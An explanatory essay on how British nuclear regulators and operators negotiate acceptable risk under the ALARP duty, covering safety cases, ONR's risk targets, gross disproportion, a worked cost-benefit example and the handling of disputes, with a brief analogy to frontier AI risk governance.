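# How regulators and operators negotiate acceptable risk under goal-based safety regulation

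## What goal-based safety regulation leaves undecided

Goal-based safety regulation, sometimes called goal-setting or outcome-based regulation, sets the outcome a firm must achieve and leaves the firm to decide how to achieve it and to prove that it has. Britain applies it to all kinds of workplaces, including nuclear power stations. The firm legally responsible for a nuclear plant is its operator, known in British law and guidance as the "dutyholder". The operator's central duty is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable".

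Suppose an operator could spend £20 million on another backup pump for a reactor's cooling system, which would make an already unlikely accident somewhat less likely. If the law listed the pumps every reactor must have, the list would settle whether the operator has to buy this one. A goal-based duty leaves that to be decided case by case. The operator makes the first judgment, the regulator may disagree, and a court can overrule them both if the dispute reaches it.

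### Fixed limits and open duties

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects British nuclear sites, distinguishes goal-based duties from prescriptive ones in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). A goal-based duty uses qualitative words, usually some test of reasonableness, and usually lets the operator choose its approach. A prescriptive duty fixes a definite objective or the means of reaching it. ONR's examples are a numerical limit on radiation dose and a requirement to consult a named party. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the working name for the British duty. The statutes mostly use "so far as is reasonably practicable", but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable in *ALARP "at a glance"*, except in formal legal documents.

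A fixed limit and a goal can protect the same worker. To check a dose limit, an inspector compares the worker's recorded dose with the limit. But British radiation regulations also require the employer to restrict exposure so far as is reasonably practicable, so the employer may still have to reduce a dose that is only half the limit. A dosimeter can't determine whether extra shielding or a remote-handling tool would reduce the dose further, or whether the reduction would be worth the trouble. In *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with the nuclear industry and the regulators, the UK government asks both sides to keep clear which requirements are goals and which are fixed limits.

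Prescriptive rules also involve a judgement about cost, since whoever set a dose limit could have set a lower one. The rule-maker makes that judgement in advance for every plant, whereas under a goal-based duty an operator and an inspector make it later, when they are considering a particular pump.

### From a coal mine to the nuclear site licence

The phrase "reasonably practicable" was already in British statutes when the Court of Appeal explained it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim by a miner's widow. The Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on the mine owner to keep the roof and sides of underground roadways secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach (CASCAIDr's case summary, 2017). The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Lord Justice Asquith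 pictured a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and on the other the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner had to show that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Asquith left the owner to weigh the two and justify the result, and he gave no figure for either.

Edwards interpreted a few words in a large body of otherwise prescriptive rules. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review all of them. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 subordinate instruments under them. Some had outlasted the work they regulated, including the Felt Hats Manufacture Regulations 1902 and a set of 1921 regulations for a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. The committee thought that having so much law led people to see safety as something inspectors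 provided. In its view the primary responsibility lay "with those who create the risks and those who work with them".

The Robens committee admitted that the old prescriptive system had not obviously failed. Annual deaths in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The committee's case against prescription was largely a forecast that deaths might stop falling and that new chemicals and processes would arrive faster than anyone could write rules for them.

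They also wrote that rules laying down precise methods are rigid, but that "lack of precision creates uncertainty". They proposed putting broad objectives in regulations and the technical detail in codes and guidance that officials could revise easily. One of their models was the Alkali Act, which required factories to use "the best practicable means" of preventing offensive smoke and gases. The chief inspector held close discussions with everyone concerned, then published the standards that would presumptively satisfy the Act. Bargaining over what counts as enough was therefore part of the design before the modern law existed.

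The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed. Sections 2 and 3 require employers to protect their employees, and other people whom their work might harm, so far as is reasonably practicable. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, a retrospective written fifty years later, people still disagree about whether the underlying philosophy was a transformation for the better or a naïve mistake.

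Nuclear plants had their own licensing regime before Robens reported. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, an operator needs a site licence. ONR attaches conditions to the licence, and its *Technical Inspection Guide* on safety documentation describes most of them as goal-setting too. Condition 23 requires an "adequate" safety case for any operation that may affect safety, but "adequate", like "reasonable", sets no numerical standard.

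### The safety case

In a safety case, a firm sets out its reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use, along with the evidence for them. ONR's *Safety cases* (2026) is the current guide to what inspectors should expect in one. The top level consists of claims, such as that the reactor fuel will stay intact as a barrier to the release of radioactive material in normal running and in foreseeable faults. Arguments explain why the evidence supports each claim. The evidence may be engineering calculations, test results, operating records or data on how well staff perform a task.

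In practice, a safety case is a set of documents, typically an overall safety report, reports on individual facilities beneath it, and a large base of analyses and records. Together they describe the plant, examine what could go wrong, and try to show that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Maintenance schedules, emergency plans and operating rules, which are the limits within which staff must keep the plant, also come out of the safety case. ONR expects the safety case to identify the weaknesses in its own argument.

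The operator may hire contractors to do much of the work on its safety case, but it must understand the case well enough to run the plant by it, and it remains legally responsible for the case whoever drafts it. The case must also be fit for independent review. ONR's specialists may then assess it, generally by sampling, because it contains too many calculations to check them all. At some stages, such as before construction or first operation, ONR may set a hold point, which the operator may not pass until ONR releases it. About every ten years, the operator reviews the whole case against current standards. "Approval" is a slightly misleading word for ONR's role, because ONR permits the next step while the operator remains answerable for the argument.

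An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that whoever writes the safety case wants it to show that the risk is acceptable. ONR's guide for inspectors reprints the findings of Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. He criticised safety cases that were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, and he called them self-fulfilling prophecies. Some had been left unused, and operators at the Nimrod's own base did not know that the original safety case existed. One military accident cannot show how common such cases are at nuclear sites, but ONR considers the lessons relevant enough to include in the guide.

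### What "reasonable" costs

There are good reasons to regulate this way. An operator knows its own plant better than any legislator. A duty to reduce risk still applies when technology changes, whereas a specific rule, such as one about felt hats, goes out of date. A firm that has to make the safety argument itself also finds it harder to claim that it was just following the rules. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), Ragnar Löfstedt's review of British health and safety law for the government, reports that respondents to its call for evidence overwhelmingly supported keeping the "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualification.

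Supporting the phrase is easier than agreeing on what it requires. ONR reduces the duty to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should it not do it? The first is easy to answer for the pump. The second depends on how unlikely the accident is, how much the pump would help, and how far the cost must exceed the benefit to justify a refusal. Two competent engineers can disagree on all three. Each may also want another study before agreeing, and the duty does not specify how many studies are enough.

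Industry representatives told the UK government, in the work that led to *Ways of Working*, that they found it hard to know when "enough evidence is enough", and that this doubt sometimes led to excessively cautious decisions, extra paperwork and delay. The complaint is plausible, but it comes from the regulated industry and was taken up by a government that wants to build more reactors. *Ways of Working* does not quantify these effects. The same uncertainty can also lead to less evidence, because wording that lets a cautious inspector ask for another study also lets a persuasive operator omit one.

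Only a court can finally settle what is "reasonably practicable", and courts are slow. Matrix Legal Support Service (2011), in *New Judgment*, reported the end of a dispute over whether employers were liable for the hearing loss of knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had been exposed to noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. The Supreme Court ruled for the employers in 2011, by three votes to two, more than twenty years after the period in question ended on 1 January 1990. An operator with a reactor to restart cannot wait that long, so for most practical purposes "reasonably practicable" comes to mean what the regulator will accept at that plant.

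### Negotiation, capture and the safety margin

The regime therefore requires operators and regulators to negotiate. In *Ways of Working* the government asks them to approach each other with "the mindset of achieving a consensus" on when the evidence is sufficient. It also warns regulators against becoming so closely involved that they appear to give "tacit" approval before any formal assessment. ONR's inspectors may help an operator understand its legal obligations, but they must judge for themselves whether it has met them.

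Regulatory capture, by contrast, is a condition in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's. It would suggest capture if a regulator habitually accepted arguments it had not examined, or based its decisions on the operator's convenience. Frequent meetings and frequent agreement do not show capture, since a healthy goal-based regime would produce plenty of both. Outsiders rarely see enough of the regulator's reasoning to tell whether it has been captured. They tend to see only the result, which is often a change in a safety margin.

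A safety margin is the difference between the conditions a system is allowed to reach and those at which engineers expect it to fail. For example, a hypothetical pressure vessel is expected to burst at 100 bar, but there have been so few tests that the true figure could be as low as 80 bar. The operating rule caps the pressure at 70 bar, which gives a margin of 30 bar, and the operator now asks to run the vessel at 80 bar.

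- If new tests have shown that the vessel cannot burst below 92 bar, the higher cap leaves 12 bar of clearance below the worst plausible case. The old cap left 10. The margin has fallen from 30 to 20, and the vessel is if anything better protected than before.
- If there are no new tests, the new cap sits exactly at the pressure where the vessel might fail. The margin has again fallen from 30 to 20.

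The first case is a justified reduction. The second is margin erosion, a reduction in safety margin accepted without new evidence that the smaller margin is safe. The margin is the same size in both, so only the evidence behind the reduction can distinguish them. Real disputes are harder because the new evidence is often a new calculation on old data, and people can reasonably disagree about how much weight it deserves. ONR lists "unjustified erosion of conservatism" among the symptoms of a poor safety case, but the same guide also warns against accumulating undue pessimism, so whether a reduction is acceptable depends on whether it is justified.

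Margins can also shrink without anyone requesting a change. As a plant ages, its materials weaken, and the point of failure falls towards the unchanged cap. This is also margin erosion if the operator and the regulator let the plant keep running without evidence that the remaining margin is enough.

Pressure in the other direction is called ratcheting, which means that demands increase without a rise in estimated risk. This can be justified. If the price of the £20 million pump fell to £2 million, for example, the operator would find it much harder to refuse, even though the reactor was no more dangerous. Operators have better grounds for complaint when the inspector wants more although neither the risk nor the available measures have changed, or when an assessment of a very unlikely event combines several cautious assumptions, a practice that *Ways of Working* singles out as needing care.

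Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, raises the same question because developers largely write their own criteria for acceptable risk and their own arguments for having met them. No agreed figure defines when a developer has done enough, so somebody has to decide whether reducing a risk further is worth the effort.

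## How acceptable risk is calculated in British nuclear regulation

ONR publishes targets for the radiation doses and accident risks at a nuclear site, which its inspectors use mainly to decide where to spend their time. These targets do not determine whether an operator has done enough to meet its legal duty. To establish that, the operator may have to put a price on an accident that has never happened and compare it with the cost of making that accident less likely.

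### The tolerability framework

In 1992 HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and in 2001 it extended the approach to other kinds of work in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. ONR still uses the resulting tolerability framework. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes its three regions:

- An unacceptable risk is so high that ONR would allow it only in exceptional circumstances.
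- A tolerable risk is one that people will live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody controls it properly and keeps reducing it where possible.
- A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that ONR won't normally use its inspectors' time to reduce it further.

ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the handbook inspectors use to assess safety cases, gives the boundaries between the regions as yearly risks of death. A risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both.

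A worker who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year would have about a 4% chance of being killed over a forty-year career. ONR describes unacceptable risks as too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing and mining, and compares broadly acceptable risks with crossing the road. The tolerable region lies between the two. For workers, the risk at the top of this region is a thousand times the risk at the bottom, and most activities in the nuclear industry fall within it.

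The framework is policy and has no legal force. The legal duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable applies in all three regions. The operator of an old radioactive waste store may have done everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk, because the store can't simply be shut down. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable may still break the law by neglecting a cheap improvement. The boundaries may also change, since *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended that the government define tolerable risk instead of leaving it to individual regulators.

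### Basic safety levels and objectives

ONR has translated the framework into nine numerical targets. Each has an upper figure, the basic safety level, and a lower one, the basic safety objective. In principle, these mark the top and bottom of the tolerable region.

Some of the targets are doses in normal operation, which ONR gives in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for the harm it is likely to do to the body. Other targets are accident risks. These are the main ones in ONR's current edition:

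| Target | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose in normal operation, employee working with radiation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose in normal operation, other employee on the site | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Yearly dose in normal operation, person off the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly risk of death from accidents, any one person on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
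| Yearly risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR expects a new plant to meet every basic safety level. An existing plant may not, because its designers worked to older standards or its equipment has deteriorated. If the level is also a legal limit, the operator must get back below it. Otherwise, ONR lets the plant keep running only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement can be made in the short term. ONR also wants a plan for reducing the risk as soon as possible afterwards, and it considers shutting the plant down.

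An inspector who finds that a risk is below the objective checks whether the estimate is credible and then stops asking for further reductions, but the operator isn't entitled to stop looking for them. ONR says that operators should not generally use the objectives as design targets, although the word "objective" can suggest that they are targets. In July 2026 ONR (2026) proposed calling them "regulatory focus levels" instead, to make clearer that they are instructions to inspectors about where to look.

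### Turning a risk into a dose

The off-site objective of 0.02 mSv a year comes from the one-in-a-million boundary. ONR assumes that radiation gives a member of the general population a 5% risk of death per sievert. Dividing the acceptable risk by the risk per sievert gives the acceptable dose:

0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts per year = 0.02 mSv per year

By the same conversion, the legal limit for people off the site, 1 mSv a year, corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000. This is half the maximum the framework allows for a member of the public.

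For workers, ONR uses a slightly lower figure of 4% per sievert. The legal limit of 20 mSv then corresponds to a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000, just under the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.025 mSv, which ONR considers well below what is reasonably practicable for people who routinely work with radiation. ONR instead uses an objective of 1 mSv, reduced from 2 mSv in 2006 as doses across the industry fell. At 1 mSv the yearly risk is about 4 in 100,000, forty times the broadly acceptable figure. ONR acknowledges the mismatch and defends the objective as consistent with ALARP. Unlike the off-site objective, which started from a judgement about risk, the workers' objective reflects what well-run plants can achieve.

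ONR also had to divide the permitted risk between normal operation and accidents. A worker at the legal dose limit already faces a risk of 8 in 10,000, out of a maximum of 10 in 10,000, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for accidents. ONR set the basic safety level for accidents at 1 in 10,000 because such risks are hard to estimate. An operator whose workers receive much lower doses may propose a different split if it can justify it. For people off the site, the levels for normal operation and accidents add up to 1.5 in 10,000, which exceeds the public ceiling. ONR accepts this because the same person is very unlikely to face the maximum risk from both.

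ONR's July 2026 proposals would raise the off-site figure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. At 5% per sievert, the new dose corresponds to a yearly risk of 5 in a million. Yet ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the consultation draft, keeps the broadly acceptable boundary at 1 in a million and describes the new focus levels as marking that boundary. ONR justifies the change by the doses people might receive around existing and modern plants and by how accurately such small doses can be measured. It doesn't claim that radiation is less harmful than it previously thought. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR intends to publish the final edition by the end of the year.

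### The linear no-threshold assumption

Dividing by 5% per sievert works only if risk is proportional to dose at every level of dose. This is the linear no-threshold assumption, which implies that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

Critics usually object that the assumption is unreliable at very low doses. Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from people who received far larger doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. If a million people each received the off-site objective of one fifty-thousandth of a sievert, the assumption would predict one death among them, and no study could distinguish that death from the cancers they would develop anyway. Critics argue that the body may repair such slight damage completely, which would make the true number zero, but it could also be higher than one. The main argument for keeping the straight line is that nobody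 has established a safe threshold and a regulator has to use some number.

The assumption that every dose does some harm matters a great deal to a duty like ALARP. It means that every reduction does some good, so an operator can refuse to reduce doses further only because of the cost. If doses below, say, 1 mSv were harmless, an operator whose neighbours received 0.5 mSv would have no harm left to reduce, however cheap extra shielding was.

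ONR relies on the same proportionality in its targets for accidents at a single facility. At the basic safety level, accidents that would give someone off the site a dose between 0.1 and 1 mSv may happen once a year. The permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in dose, to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 mSv. At the top of each of the four lower bands, dose multiplied by frequency comes to 1 mSv a year, or a 1 in 20,000 risk of death, so the four together contribute 2 in 10,000. ONR assumes that a dose above 1,000 mSv is certain to kill, which adds 1 in 10,000 and brings the total to 3 in 10,000. Allowing for changes in the weather reduces the risk to a close neighbour to about 2 in 100,000, because the wind doesn't always blow towards the same house.

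ONR warns against stretching the assumption to calculate cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses to large numbers of people. But its target for accidents that kill 100 or more people relies on a similar calculation, because ONR expects most of those deaths to come from very low doses to very large populations. It counts only deaths in the United Kingdom, and only over 100 years. These limits followed research that ONR commissioned, but they are still choices. Because deaths abroad are excluded, a plume of radioactive material that drifted out to sea and over another country would count for less than one that drifted inland.

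### Relevant good practice

Inspectors usually start with relevant good practice rather than with this arithmetic. ONR defines relevant good practice as standards for controlling risk that it has recognised as satisfying the law when an operator applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Best practice normally goes beyond what the law requires, and ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider it.

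ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice, which have a special legal status, come first. Published guidance from regulators is next, followed by other written standards, such as those of professional institutes and international bodies. Unwritten but well-established industry practice comes last. An operator may use a different method but must show that the result is at least as safe.

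For an everyday hazard, following the relevant standard is generally enough. The people who wrote it have often weighed the costs and risks already, so repeating the exercise at every plant would waste time. Following a standard may not be enough to settle the case of the £20 million backup pump, because a reactor accident could have severe consequences and ONR expects the operator to ask whether it can reasonably go further. If the design is new, there may be no standard that fits.

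Good practice also changes as engineers learn from accidents elsewhere, so an old plant may fall short at its ten-yearly review even though nothing in it has changed. The operator must then close the gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. When judging this, it may consider the plant's age and how much longer it will run.

### Gross disproportion

*Edwards* set the test of gross disproportion but gave no figure for it. ONR says the courts have since given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. It also has no formula of its own.

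Most judgements about gross disproportion are qualitative, but an operator that wants to support its argument with a cost-benefit analysis needs a number for "gross". This number is the disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the operator may refuse a safety measure. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of expected harm, compared with up to £1 under a factor of 1.

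ONR's figures come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, where John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of no more than three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high. ONR takes ten as its starting point for high risks and expects a very high degree of disproportion when a plant exceeds a basic safety level. For the wide range of risks in between, operators and inspectors have Locke's two endpoints and the principle that a higher risk calls for a higher factor. This is little guidance for decisions that may involve tens of millions of pounds, although it is hard to see how anyone could derive the right factor from first principles.

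The rules about what belongs on each side of the comparison are firmer. The operator may count the price of the measure, the cost of installing it and training staff to use it, and the profit lost while the plant is shut. It may not argue that it cannot afford the measure, because ONR holds every operator to the same standard whatever its resources. On the other side, the operator multiplies the likelihood of an accident by the harm it would do, expressed in money. The harm usually includes clean-up and wider economic damage if the accident would affect people off the site. Only reasonably foreseeable risks count, and ONR cites *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) for this.

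ONR also bars operators from basing their whole case on cost-benefit analysis or using it to excuse poor engineering. They can't use it to reject relevant good practice either, unless the alternative is demonstrably at least as good.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. They are also undiscounted, so £1 of harm prevented forty years from now counts as much as £1 of harm prevented tomorrow.

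A reactor has 40 years left to run. The operator estimates that a certain kind of severe accident would happen once in 100,000 years and cost £10 billion, including deaths, clean-up and economic losses. A new safety system would cost £8 million and halve the frequency of the accident.

1. The expected cost of the accident is £10 billion ÷ 100,000, or £100,000 a year.
2. Halving the frequency saves £50,000 a year.
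3. Over 40 years, the benefit is £2 million.

The system costs four times as much as the harm it would prevent. The operator could refuse to install it with a factor of 1 or with Locke's factor of 2 for low risks. With a factor of 10, it would have to spend up to £20 million, so it must install the system.

Whether this counts as a high risk depends on which target the inspector applies. If the accident could kill 100 people, a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year is at the basic safety level for such accidents, which points towards a factor of 10. The risk to any one neighbour is also no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, but that is only a tenth of the basic safety level for individuals, so an operator would prefer to use the individual target.

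Now suppose that the operator's engineers redo their analysis and estimate the accident frequency at once in 400,000 years. The benefit falls to £0.5 million. Even with a factor of 10, the operator would have to spend at most £5 million, so it would no longer have to pay for the £8 million system, even though the reactor itself has not changed.

ONR warns inspectors against being drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to get just under a target, since a small change in an estimate doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. A fourfold change isn't small, though, and the new estimate may well be the better one. Experience can't show which is right, because the reactor is almost certain to get through its remaining 40 years without the accident either way, with a chance of 99.96% under the first estimate and 99.99% under the second. Inspectors therefore have to examine the models and data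 behind the estimate and test how much the result changes under different assumptions.

The £10 billion estimate of the consequences is just as open to argument. If half of it is economic damage that the operator thinks it should leave out, the benefit falls from £2 million to £1 million, and the system costs eight times as much as the harm it prevents. With a factor of 10, the operator would still have to install it, but only just. Discounting the original £2 million at 3.5% a year has a similar effect, reducing it to about £1.1 million.

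The benefit also depends on how long the plant will keep running. With 10 years left instead of 40, the benefit is £0.5 million and the operator can refuse the upgrade. An operator could cite early closure to avoid an upgrade and then apply to keep running. To guard against this, ONR accepts such arguments only when the closure date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than 10 years away.

The operator might also find a new procedure that costs £1 million and reduces the frequency of the accident by 40%. Its benefit is £1.6 million, so it passes even with a factor of 1. But if the procedure and the safety system deal with the same faults, and using both would still only halve the original frequency, then adding the safety system after the procedure brings only £0.4 million of benefit. The system would then cost twenty times its benefit, and the operator could refuse it even with a factor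 of 10.

If the operator had considered the safety system first, it would have had to install the system, and the procedure would have added nothing. The result therefore depends on the order of comparison, which is one reason ONR wants operators to start with the safest option and work down, and generally prefers engineered protection to procedures that depend on people following them.

Perhaps £5 million of the £8 million is profit the operator would lose while the reactor was shut for the work. If the operator could do the work during a planned shutdown, ONR would not let it count that loss. The cost would then fall to £3 million, against the original benefit of £2 million, and the operator would have to install the system even with a factor of two.

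The calculation may not matter if similar reactors already have the safety system as standard. An inspector can then treat the system as relevant good practice, and the operator would need to offer something equally safe or show why an older plant should be an exception. The operator's most promising reply is probably that the other reactors are not similar enough for the practice to be relevant. The two sides would then argue about pipework, fuel and operating history, and might never discuss the disproportion factor.

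## How regulators and operators settle a disputed safety case

A dispute over a safety case, such as whether one reactor is similar enough to another, usually ends when the operator adds a safeguard to the plant, the inspectors accept a better explanation, or one side can no longer wait. Much of the negotiation happens in meetings and letters, before anyone takes formal action.

### From the first meeting to the submission

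For a new reactor, talks begin before the operator needs any permission. According to ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024), the first step is a voluntary assessment of the design by ONR and the Environment Agency. ONR then licenses a particular company to use a particular site, and the company needs further permissions to build, commission and run the reactor. ONR does not license the design, and it can grant the site licence without having approved the design. However, ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* requires ONR to be satisfied with the site and the safety case for the proposed installation before granting the licence.

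The obstacles at this stage may have little to do with engineering. In 2022 ONR withheld a licence for the Sizewell C power station because of the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of some of the land. It granted the licence after the company resolved both issues, but the company still needed permission to start nuclear construction, according to an ONR statement reprinted in BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*.

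Early meetings are useful because a design costs less to change before it is built. Wahlström (2007) points out in *Reflections on regulatory oversight of nuclear power plants* that design decisions build on earlier ones, so designers lose freedom and modifications cost more as a project goes on. If an operator learns that ONR is interested in a £20 million backup pump while the pump room is still being designed, it may be able to fit one for much less. In *Ways of Working*, the UK government asks both sides to agree on a programme of meetings before any key decision, keep a record of them, and identify the likely relevant good practice at the start. It also asks inspectors to make clear when they are only giving advice.

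The two sides may also agree on what the operator has to calculate. *Nuclear regulatory decision making* (Kaufer and Murley, 2005) includes agreeing on the analyses among the basic elements of a regulator's decision. This agreement can determine the result. In the worked example above, an early agreement to leave out economic damage would have halved the calculated benefit of the new safety system.

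The operator then submits its safety case, or a proposed change to it if the plant already has one. Inspectors compare the documents with the plant's condition and send the operator their queries. The last step in ONR's guide to this work is rating the submission.

If an inspector asks why there is no backup pump, the operator can redo the analysis and argue that the accident is less likely than it first thought. It can offer something cheaper, such as a connection for a mobile pump, or accept a limit on the reactor's power until it has a permanent solution. It can also promise to install the pump during the next planned shutdown, or buy the pump. Any reply except buying the pump may lead to more queries.

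Some of this exchange never reaches the safety case. The UK government says the operator should use "ongoing engagement" as well as written evidence to demonstrate that risk is ALARP. This is sensible up to a point, because an engineer can sometimes clear up in a ten-minute conversation what would take weeks to write up. But an outsider, or an inspector who joins the project five years later, can't examine a conversation unless somebody wrote it down.

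### Permission without full compliance

ONR controls the next step through six "primary powers" in the site licence: specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. It can create a hold point by specifying one, or by notifying or directing the operator not to continue. ONR releases this kind of hold point only by issuing a formal consent. The legal reference service Lexis+ lists pouring the first nuclear concrete and loading fuel as typical hold points.

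At a hold point, ONR has to decide both whether the operator is complying with the law and whether it may proceed. The UK government's *Ways of Working* states that ONR may grant the release and take no enforcement action even when the operator falls short of full compliance. When ONR judges compliance with the ALARP duty, it may weigh only the risk and the sacrifice within that operator's own business. When it decides how to respond to a shortfall, it may also consider the operator's history and some wider matters, such as the effect on risks at other operators' sites.

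Suppose an inspector concludes that the backup pump is reasonably practicable, but the manufacturer needs 14 months to deliver it. The plant is a new store for radioactive waste that currently sits in a leaking building. If ONR kept the store closed until the pump arrived, the waste would stay in the leaking building that long. ONR could find that the operator has not yet done enough and still let the store open, on condition that the operator fits the pump by an agreed date.

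Regulators elsewhere use the same kind of discretion. If a minor safety feature is deficient, Wahlström thinks it may be suitable to let the plant run until its next planned outage, but a deficiency in a major safety system can justify revoking the licence immediately. He admits that these decisions are difficult because they usually involve engineering judgement, and that the regulator and the plant may have to work out a reasonable strategy together.

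The risk is that the temporary arrangement becomes permanent. If the operator postpones the pump at one outage and again at the next, it gets the lower standard without having won the argument for it. If the original case relied on the pump, that would be margin erosion. Anyone who saw only ONR's consent could not tell whether ONR had found the operator compliant or had accepted a promise.

If persuasion fails, ONR can take enforcement action, such as issuing an improvement notice, which orders a firm to fix a breach of the law by a set date. ONR issued one to EDF, which operates Britain's working reactors, after an incident at Hartlepool power station in November 2025, and EDF has complied with it.

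An operator that thinks ONR is wrong can ask for a second opinion, preferably from a separate part of ONR, or take the dispute to more senior staff. The UK government wants those senior staff to have the relevant expertise and not to back their junior colleagues automatically. It describes statutory appeals, where they exist, as a last resort because they take so long.

A settlement can also affect later disputes. Many nuclear regulators must decide whether they have "reasonable assurance" of safety, a phrase about as imprecise as "reasonably practicable". Kaufer and Murley explain that such criteria get their practical meaning from perhaps hundreds of past decisions, which some call "revealed standards". *Ways of Working* asks both sides to keep to agreed positions unless circumstances change. This protects an operator from an inspector who reopens a settled question, and the document warns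 against "ratcheting up" requirements. The same principle could protect a poor concession, because an inspector would have to show that something had changed before withdrawing it.

### What each side brings to the argument

The operator has the plant's records and the people who did the calculations, so an inspector who doubts a result may have to ask the operator to run the model again with different assumptions. The operator also pays for much of this work, since developers cover ONR's costs as well as their own, according to BEC Business Cluster's *How the ONR is regulating new nuclear developments in the UK*.

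ONR can refuse permission or take longer to grant it, which gives it leverage over an operator that has borrowed billions of pounds for a reactor that can't earn anything yet. But the regulator is under pressure too, because workers and lenders have a stake in the half-built power station, and usually a minister is waiting for the electricity. Kaufer and Murley warn regulators to expect pressure from many sources in difficult cases, and advise them to consider how a decision will look if it turns out badly. That advice probably encourages caution, since people would notice an accident after a mistaken approval far more readily than the cost of a needless delay.

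The British government is now pushing in the other direction. *Ways of Working* asks both sides to seek consensus. The law doesn't require this, and ONR keeps its independence, but an inspector who is still unconvinced after a year of meetings may now feel some pressure to agree. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* reports that the government has also promised a Proportionality Action Plan to "reset" the nuclear sector's approach to risk.

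Once a plant is running, the operator has less to fear from a long discussion, and it also has more reason to avoid spending on new equipment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2011), a collection of guidance by senior regulators, notes that economic pressure leads operators to seek higher production and lower costs, and that they generally resist safety improvements to existing plants, known as backfits.

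Regulators haven't always been able to say no. Wahlström writes that in many of the large countries that built their own reactors, regulators were weak at first, and safety experts from reactor vendors and operators often agreed among themselves which precautions were reasonable. He suspects that some countries used regulation to protect their nuclear industries.

France has long settled nuclear safety questions through what its specialists call "technical dialogue", in which experts on each side question the other's analysis. Its regulation of other hazardous plants, such as chemical works, also relies on discussion. *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (Le Coze and Journé, 2024) describes a shift from very prescriptive checks, such as measuring the thickness of a vessel, towards safety cases based on risk analysis. Consultants very often write these cases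 for the operator, so the regional inspectors who analyse, discuss and criticise them may be arguing with a consultant rather than with the people who run the plant. If the inspectors are still dissatisfied, they can require a further review by an outside expert, whom the operator chooses and hires.

### What inspectors do in the field

The best-known British study of how inspectors bargain is Hawkins's *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), which is about river pollution. Hawkins accompanied pollution control officers at two regional water authorities and took part in their daily work for between two and two and a half years (published descriptions differ). A firm that polluted a river was liable whether or not it had meant to, and it could face criminal penalties, but the officers treated prosecution as a last resort. Hawkins contrasts their "compliance strategy", which relied on conciliation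 and bargaining, with a "sanctioning strategy" aimed at proving an offence and catching the offender.

The officers negotiated the standards as well as compliance with them. Each factory or farm needed a consent to discharge waste, and the authority worked out its terms case by case. *Compliance Without Coercion* (Reiss, 1985), a review of the book, describes what influenced the officers. They sympathised with family farms that could not easily afford new equipment. They accepted more pollution at sites poorly suited to effective controls. They tolerated some pollution if it stayed within limits, did not attract public attention and did not encourage repeat offences. But they could not set each polluter's standard arbitrarily, because every settlement invited comparison with the previous one.

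The officers' main tactic was "bargain and bluff". They exaggerated how likely and how severe penalties were, because the real penalties were light and the legal process was slow, and a polluter who knew this might have preferred to break the law. Reiss thought lawmakers should learn from this and give inspectors adequate powers, since inspectors without them are more likely to misuse their authority.

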